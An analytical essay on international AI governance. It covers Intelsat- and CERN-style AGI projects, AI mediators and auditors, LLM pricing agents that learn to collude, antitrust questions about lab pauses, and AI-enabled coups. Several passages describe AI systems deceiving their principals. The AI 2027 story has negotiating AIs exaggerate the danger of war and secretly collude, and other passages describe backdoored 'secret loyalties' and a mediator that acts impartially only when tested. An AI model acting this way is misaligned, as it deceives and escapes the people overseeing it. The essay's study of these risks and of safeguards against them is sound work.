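Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network, fits these conditions poorly, because its technology had commercial and military value and the United States could have paid for it alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) presents it as a useful addition to models such as CERN, but does not claim that it is clearly better.

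The United States wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a network that served only rich countries. In 1964 it founded the satellite organization Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired contractors to build the satellites.

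Votes were allocated by expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the country also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans alone could delay them but not block them.

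Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies accepted these terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management away from COMSAT. The Soviet Union set up a rival system in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had grown and the Cold War had ended.

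A promise to share control later is fairly believable when the country making it is losing its lead, because the others will soon be strong enough to insist on it. If AI keeps making the leader stronger, the promise has the same commitment problem as the five-year example. Hadshar also notes that the United States might then be less willing to make such a promise.

The Americans needed other countries for Intelsat in the 1960s, to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory. Allies have more leverage over AI, since the most advanced chips depend on a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, ASML. But military and civilian uses are harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model than they were in satellites, where armed forces could launch their own secret ones and leave Intelsat to carry telephone calls. Hadshar suggests limiting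 full access to a few close allies.

### Proposals for a joint AI project

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European institution that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, mostly for data centres. EU countries would start it with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. CFG notes that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, so the new institution would have to choose its research carefully.

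The plan differs from CERN in how it divides control and shares results. Votes could depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Full members could see the most sensitive research, while partial members would see only less sensitive work. The institution would publish the weights of its safer models and license riskier ones to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them remotely. A member that shared technology without permission could lose access or be expelled. These rules are sensible given AI's military and commercial value, but they give up much of the openness that made CERN attractive.

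Forethought's 2026 proposal, called "Intelsat for AGI", is more ambitious, though Forethought says the details are almost certainly wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China could join later. Members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would need permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations.

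The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies wouldn't vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

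If the treaty counted all shares, the United States would need the votes of all the other founders, or votes from elsewhere, because the nine founders together would have 67%, just enough for a two-thirds vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only shares that carry a vote, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could reach two thirds alone. The only real check would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

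Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half the computing power would be in other founders' territory, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This protects stored weights better than weights in use, because a data centre has to decrypt them to run the model. The host government might be able to seize them then, unless the hardware can keep them secret from whoever controls the building.

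Countries outside the project would get cheap access to some models and a share of the profits if they stopped training frontier models. Members would cut off AI trade with countries that refused. The Montreal Protocol also combined payments with trade restrictions, but its members were asking other countries to give up refrigerants, which had substitutes.

Miles Brundage supports a "CERN for AI", but says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the idea has a low "policy readiness level". He thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. The Intelsat version has more detail, but it would still require the leading companies to give up control of their most valuable product.

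### What AI tools could do inside such a body

A joint project would have to divide its computing power among many teams. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and a committee that reassigns them every three months. If a tenth are assigned to teams that have finished early or got stuck, 10,000 chips could sit idle for weeks. An AI system could follow each team's progress and reassign idle chips the same day. Teams would still have reason to exaggerate their needs, so the system might limit requests according to past use, as the genome project limited claims. Members would also have to tell the system whose work matters most.

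AI could check contributions too. In 1997 the genome scientists agreed to exchange raw data and have other centres reassemble it to look for errors. Software could now do that for every submission. In a project like ITER, it could read factory records and warn that a magnet will be late before its maker reports the delay. But the maker would have to open those records, which raises the same worries about secrets as using an AI auditor, and a warning wouldn't make a government pay its share.

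AI could also help teams understand each other better. For example, it could translate a Korean factory's measurements and compare them with European drawings before anyone ships a part. This might have caught some of the ITER parts that didn't fit while they were still cheap to fix. Engineers would have to check the AI's suggestions, because a wrong conversion could spread to every factory at once.

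CERN treats AI as a core capability in its strategy for 2026 to 2030. But most of ITER's big arguments have been about who builds what and who pays for delays, and better software would settle few of those.

### The case against a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging Western efforts would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. Rival labs have the expertise to notice each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives everyone else access to those systems. A single project could promise to let many companies sell its models, but it could break that promise more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

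Merging Western labs into a single project might not slow the race. The labs would have fewer rivals, but China might speed up in response. A single project would probably be easier to guard, though spies would also try harder to get in.

Forethought's 2026 proposal, by contrast, tentatively favours an international project. The disagreement depends partly on what the project would replace. Adding eight countries with votes and kill switches creates new checks on the United States if it would otherwise build AGI in a government project of its own. But a joint project removes existing checks if the alternative is several well-regulated companies.

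The genome race offers some support for keeping more than one centre. The public project had aimed to finish in 2005 but finished in 2003, partly because Celera was competing with it. The public data prevented Celera from becoming the only source of the sequence. A merger in 1998 would have avoided some duplicated work but also removed the competitive pressure on both sides.

Supporters of a single project can try to build the missing checks into it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but suggests that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to stop the project from training a new model. Staff could also raise safety disputes through a formal channel, using a representative to stay anonymous. These checks would help against carelessness, but much less against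 a government that wanted to use the project to seize power, because it could replace the board.

Countries could also pool computing power and data while leaving the most advanced models to separate labs. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes one such network, ICAIN, which people have also called a "CERN for AI". Such a network would do less to slow an AI race than a single joint project, but its members would not have to trust one project with the most powerful system.

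## How the same tools can concentrate power

Tools that help institutions reach and keep agreements could concentrate power less visibly than a single AI project would, because the parties to a deal can all gain by taking something from people outside it.

### Who gets the tools first

Suppose two firms could each gain 10 points by agreeing not to compete for each other's customers, while each of their 1,000 customers would lose 0.05 points. The firms would gain 20 points in total and the customers would lose 50. The customers could stop the deal by hiring a lawyer or threatening to switch supplier together, but they would have to organise first. If organising costs each customer 0.10 points, they would lose more by organising than by putting up with the deal, so they put up with it. If AI delegates reduce that cost to 0.01 points, each customer is 0.04 points better off organising, and they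 stop the deal.

Suppose each firm would also have to spend 12 points to negotiate and police the deal with lawyers and accountants, but only 1 point with AI.

| | Customers without AI tools | Customers with AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Firms without AI tools | No deal, because each firm would spend 12 to gain 10 | No deal, for the same reason |
| Firms with AI tools | Deal: each firm nets 9, customers lose 50 | Customers spend 10 on organising and block the deal |

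If everyone gets the tools at the same time, the customers are safe. If the firms get the tools a year before the customers do, they can use that year to make the deal hard to undo, for example by moving customers onto contracts that add 0.06 to each customer's cost of fighting it. Organising then costs each customer 0.07 in total, more than the 0.05 at stake, so it is no longer worthwhile by the time the customers get the tools.

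The customers are also tempted to leave the work to each other, because each benefits if the deal fails, whether or not they helped to stop it. Neither firm can do the same, because the deal needs both of them. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups often organise more easily than large ones for this reason. Software could collect pledges that take effect only if, say, 900 customers sign, so that nobody pays for a campaign that never starts. But a customer who expects 900 others to sign still gains by staying out.

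However, easier organising might help the customers more than the firms, because 1,000 strangers can't organise as easily as two managers who can talk over lunch. If each firm's costs had already been below 10, the firms could have made the deal before AI, and only the customers would have needed the new tools.

Forethought, whose designs for AI mediators and auditors were described earlier, expects businesses to adopt negotiation tools quickly because the tools pay for themselves, and governments and very large groups to adopt them more slowly. The richer side may also have the stronger model, and in Anthropic's trial market, people with stronger models got better prices. One remedy is for governments or charities to pay for tools for the slower side, such as a consumer association or a small country.

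### Prices that rise without a meeting

Firms that want to keep prices high also have to worry about each other. Each could win customers by undercutting the rest, as in a prisoner's dilemma, although repeated dealings can hold them together. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month at a high price and 4 a month if they compete. One that undercuts earns 18 for a month, and then they compete for good. If a seller values next month's profit at a fraction *d* of this month's, it does at least as well by keeping the price high when

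10 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 18 + 4*d* / (1 − *d*),

which means that *d* has to be at least 0.57.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, each adjusting to the profits that followed. They couldn't send each other messages and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they still earned most of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then rose again over the next few rounds. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which few real businesses could carry out.

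Language models don't need that practice. Sara Fish and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had models set prices in a similar market and told them to seek long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Prices again settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions affected how far above. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues describe this as the first such experiment with language models, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). *Institutional AI* (2026) cites later experiments that went beyond prices. In one, model-run firms divided up the products between them without communicating. In another, platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

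Most of these simulations use identical or very similar sellers, which makes collusion easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. In the example above, a seller with *d* = 0.5 would undercut, even if its rival had *d* = 0.9. Outside simulations, a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software.

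An AI mediator could repair a fragile arrangement between the sellers. If the impatient seller got 12 a month and the patient one 8, neither would want to undercut the other. Two programs that only track each other's prices might never find that split, but a mediator that talks privately with both sellers could propose it at once.

Confidential verification would also help a cartel. In the 1990s, the companies that fixed the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed, shared their monthly sales figures to catch cheats. One executive secretly recorded their meetings for the FBI. A sealed AI auditor could check the same figures, report only whether anyone had cheated, and delete everything. Fewer people would know about the cartel, and investigators would find less evidence. An auditor that a court might later need to examine should therefore keep an encrypted record that a judge can order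 opened.

The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, describes a settlement between the US Justice Department and Agri Stats, an information broker that collects and shares data from meat producers. The government alleged that the company's reports helped producers raise prices and cut output. Price-fixing is harder to prove when software sets the prices, because American law generally requires an agreement, and two programs that learn to match each other's prices may do so without one. A California law that took effect in January 2026 closes part of this gap. It bans shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data as part of a conspiracy, and also bans pressuring a business to adopt the prices they recommend.

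### A safety pause or a cartel?

The law may apply more easily to a public agreement among AI labs to slow down. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, because the labs agree not to develop or release products.

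Felstead compares several versions of a pause. Some come from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a failed safety test stops work on similar models.

| How the pause works | Does it commit the labs? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | No | Low, because they have no agreement |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Yes, through the auditor | Moderate, because one lab's failure can still hold back another's product |
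| The labs sign an agreement with one another | Yes | High, because a court might condemn it outright |
| Congress requires labs to stop at set thresholds | Yes | Mostly gone, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The auditor in the second version could be an AI system. But the parts that would make rivals trust the pause, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove in court that they had an agreement.

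Saying the pause is for safety may not help. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. Even so, a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

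The four consumers who sued the leading labs in September claim that the slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had said that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

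The request for an exemption also made people suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, as reported by Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that they would use the two together to keep out competitors. Law360's headline was *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". But Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some sympathetic senators had secured a narrow exemption in a defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

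Clearer antitrust guidance might be enough to let AI developers cooperate. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and Just Security reports that employees of leading AI developers often blame their own lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of cooperation. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026), the two agencies began considering new guidelines in February and took comments until 21 May. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that competition agencies have the authority or expertise to weigh safety against competition.

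The guidance could include a test of who profits from a pause. A pause saves the labs money on training while subscribers keep paying, so sincere labs should be willing to pass those savings on. They should also be willing to let an outsider decide when the pause ends. Labs that also insisted on agreeing on prices or dividing up customers would be much harder to believe.

### Bargains over other countries' heads

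No competition authority polices deals between great powers. Suppose two powers, A and B, are choosing between two deals. The first would give A 60 points and B 40 and leave a third country, C, unaffected. The second would give A 70 and B 50, but C would lose 45. An AI mediator that looks for the deal A and B like best will propose the second, unless someone has told it to count C's losses.

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed in a secret protocol to divide Poland and much of the rest of eastern Europe between them. The Soviet government denied until 1989 that the protocol existed. A milder worry arose after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* says that US allies might learn of the two leaders' bargains, including ones on technology controls and Taiwan, only afterwards. China's account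 of the meeting called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, while the White House fact sheet didn't mention it. Liu doesn't report a hidden deal on AI, and the two countries' new trade board seems not to cover AI or advanced chips.

The United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, in order to discourage secret ones. A country can't rely on an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice or any other UN body. But two states with treaty-following AI agents wouldn't need the court to enforce a secret deal, because they could instruct the agents to follow a text that nobody else had seen. Inspectors who certify such agents could refuse to approve any that follow unpublished texts.

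### Whoever controls the broker

A mediator can favour one side without breaking any rule. In the 100-point dispute, both sides would rather accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 points than fight. If the mediator always proposes giving A 66 points instead of 60, B loses 6 points each time and still has good reason to accept. Over a hundred such disputes, B loses 600 points and may never notice.

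B could test for bias by giving the mediator the same dispute twice, the second time with the names swapped. A neutral mediator should give each position the same result whoever holds it. This test could reveal a simple preference for one country, but it might miss a hidden loyalty, in which a model behaves impartially in tests and favours the party it secretly serves only in real disputes.

The company that runs the mediator could also read what the parties tell it and pass one side's limit to the other. Governments have used this kind of access before. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and made sure they could read the messages. *The Washington Post* reported in its 2020 account of the operation that American intelligence was reading President Sadat's messages to Cairo during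 the 1978 Camp David talks. President Carter, who mediated those talks, therefore probably knew more about Egypt's position than the Egyptians had chosen to tell him.

The provider could also withdraw the service, or a government could force it to. In 2022 the European Union ordered SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to cut off several Russian banks. It would be harder for the parties to replace a mediator that helped them run hundreds of agreements and held all the records than one they had used only once.

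States can put pressure on AI companies too. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* reports that the government cancelled a contract with Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI took over the contract, and the Department of War threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A foreign government that used an American AI mediator would have to consider what else the US government might ask of the company behind it.

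Rivals could protect themselves by using two or three mediators from different countries and investigating when their proposals differ. Each rival could also keep its own copy of the records, so that losing one provider wouldn't end the agreement. Someone would still have to run the infrastructure the mediators share, and Reid and colleagues include the capture of that infrastructure among the failures they examine.

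The broker could even serve none of the parties. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a fictional story to forecast how AI might develop. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are close to war, and their AI systems help them negotiate peace. Both countries agree to replace those systems with a jointly built one, called Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce the treaty. But the two AI systems have exaggerated the danger of war to get people to accept the plan. They have also made a bargain with each other to have Consensus-1 protect their own interests, in proportion to their power. Consensus-1 runs on tamper-evident hardware, which reassures both governments, but it later kills nearly everyone.

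A story isn't evidence that this will happen, but this one shows a gap in some of the checks described earlier. Matching hashes and tamper-proof cases can show two governments that neither has altered the system, but not what the system is trying to do. Governments could reduce the risk by barring the AI systems that negotiate a treaty from building its enforcer, and by giving the enforcer narrow rules that people can check.

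### Leaders who need fewer people

All these routes leave some power with the people who carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Gorbachev tried to seize power, but officers in an elite unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the unit did not attack. Leaders can't do much if soldiers, civil servants and workers refuse, so they have to bargain with them, usually without calling it that.

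Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for many people to cooperate in a coup. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If obedient AI systems replace 180 of them, the chance rises to about 67%. Replacing people also shifts power to the leader. Officers can demand promises while the leader still needs the army, but nobody can enforce those promises once machines have replaced the officers.

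Forethought describes three ways AI could concentrate power. First, institutions could openly replace people with AI that is loyal to whoever is in charge. In one scenario, an army buys robots during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which to obey when the two conflict. Second, developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the systems they help build. Third, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system.

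Some of these routes have more evidence behind them than others. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, so secret loyalties are possible in at least a simple form. The case for the other steps rests mostly on reasoning about systems that didn't exist when Forethought wrote. Models have improved a great deal since, but armies still consist mainly of people. Forethought says the first two routes also depend on governments or armies using the AI in important roles, which gives legislatures time to set conditions. But it notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter might not have to replace the whole army.

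Its remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and having independent groups search them for secret loyalties. Several companies should supply an army's AI, and no one person should command enough of it to take over. Law-following and treaty-following agents would help too, because they could refuse an illegal order, as the officers did in 1991.

Using several suppliers protects a government from one company's hidden loyalty, but it also lets a leader who dislikes one company's safeguards buy from another. A law requiring the same safeguards from every supplier would avoid this. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the protections on the way to seizing power, but thinks some would be hard for the leader to remove alone. It hopes leaders will support the protections now, while none of them knows who would end up in charge.

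### Building the safer tools first

Coup plotters also have a coordination problem. An officer might join a coup only if enough others would, but asking them is dangerous because a loyal officer will report the plot. A confidential tool could protect the plotters by collecting their answers and revealing them only if enough officers said yes. Callisto, an American non-profit, has used much the same idea to help victims of sexual assault confidentially, by putting them in touch only if they name the same attacker.

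Forethought recognises this problem, so it recommends "defence-favoured" coordination tools instead of faster progress on all of them. It expects very large benefits, including fewer wars and a better chance for AI developers to slow down together. People will probably build the tools anyway because they are so useful, so those who worry about misuse can do more by shaping them early. Better coordination could also help the rest of society resist cartels and coups.

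Some designs look fairly safe. A facilitator that works in the open is hard to use for a conspiracy, and so is software that everyone can use to look for loopholes in an organisation's rules. Forethought also suggests using AI to compare a public body's confidential records with its public statements. It thinks closer checking could have prevented hundreds of wrongful prosecutions in the British Post Office case, which resulted from a faulty computer system.

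The confidential tools are harder to judge. If too many people can see the data, a company or state could use it for surveillance, and if nobody can, criminals could use the tools to collude. Forethought doesn't know how best to balance these risks. It expects faster progress on some of these tools to be good on balance, but isn't sure which ones, and calls the overall question open.

A well-meaning group that speeds up negotiation software in general could make things worse, even if people would have built the software anyway. In the example of the two firms, the customers were safe if they got the tools at the same time as the firms, but lost if the firms got them a year earlier. The group's money would do more good if it went to consumer groups, oversight bodies and small countries, which the market is likely to serve last.

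### What separates cooperation from capture

The same mediator or auditor could serve a broad agreement or a narrow one. The table lists four questions that help tell them apart.

| Question | Broad cooperation | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access? | Outsiders get comparable tools at about the same time | The parties get them first and use the lead to lock others out |
| Who can inspect? | Independent bodies can test the system, and a court can open its records | Only the owner can, or the system deletes everything |
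| Who can leave? | Parties can change provider and keep their records | Leaving the provider means losing the agreement |
| Who speaks for outsiders? | Someone the parties didn't choose, with power to demand compensation | Nobody, or someone the parties appointed |

Openness and secrecy can partly coexist. An auditor can keep a lab's training code secret while the public knows that the auditor exists, who uses it and which questions it answers. Disclosing the use of a confidential mediator would lose a cartel nearly everything, but would do little harm to two companies with an honest reason to use one.

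The right to leave needs more care, because a promise that anyone can drop at will isn't worth much. ITER's members couldn't leave for the first ten years, which helped hold the project together. But a party can commit to an agreement without committing to the company that runs the software, and it should be especially wary of an arrangement that requires it to do both.

Representing outsiders is probably the hardest part to arrange. If a mediator counted the customers' losses, it would never propose the two firms' deal, in which the firms gain 20 and the customers lose 50. A deal in which the firms gain 80 and the customers lose 50 should go ahead with compensation, so the customers need a representative who can bargain for them. Giving every customer a veto would stop good deals along with bad ones.

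Outsiders may also disagree with each other. In the case against the AI companies, the four subscribers speak for people who would lose from slower progress. Other people would be safer if the labs slowed down, and many of them have never paid for a subscription. The companies are the only parties in the case likely to argue for them, and the companies might also profit from the delay.
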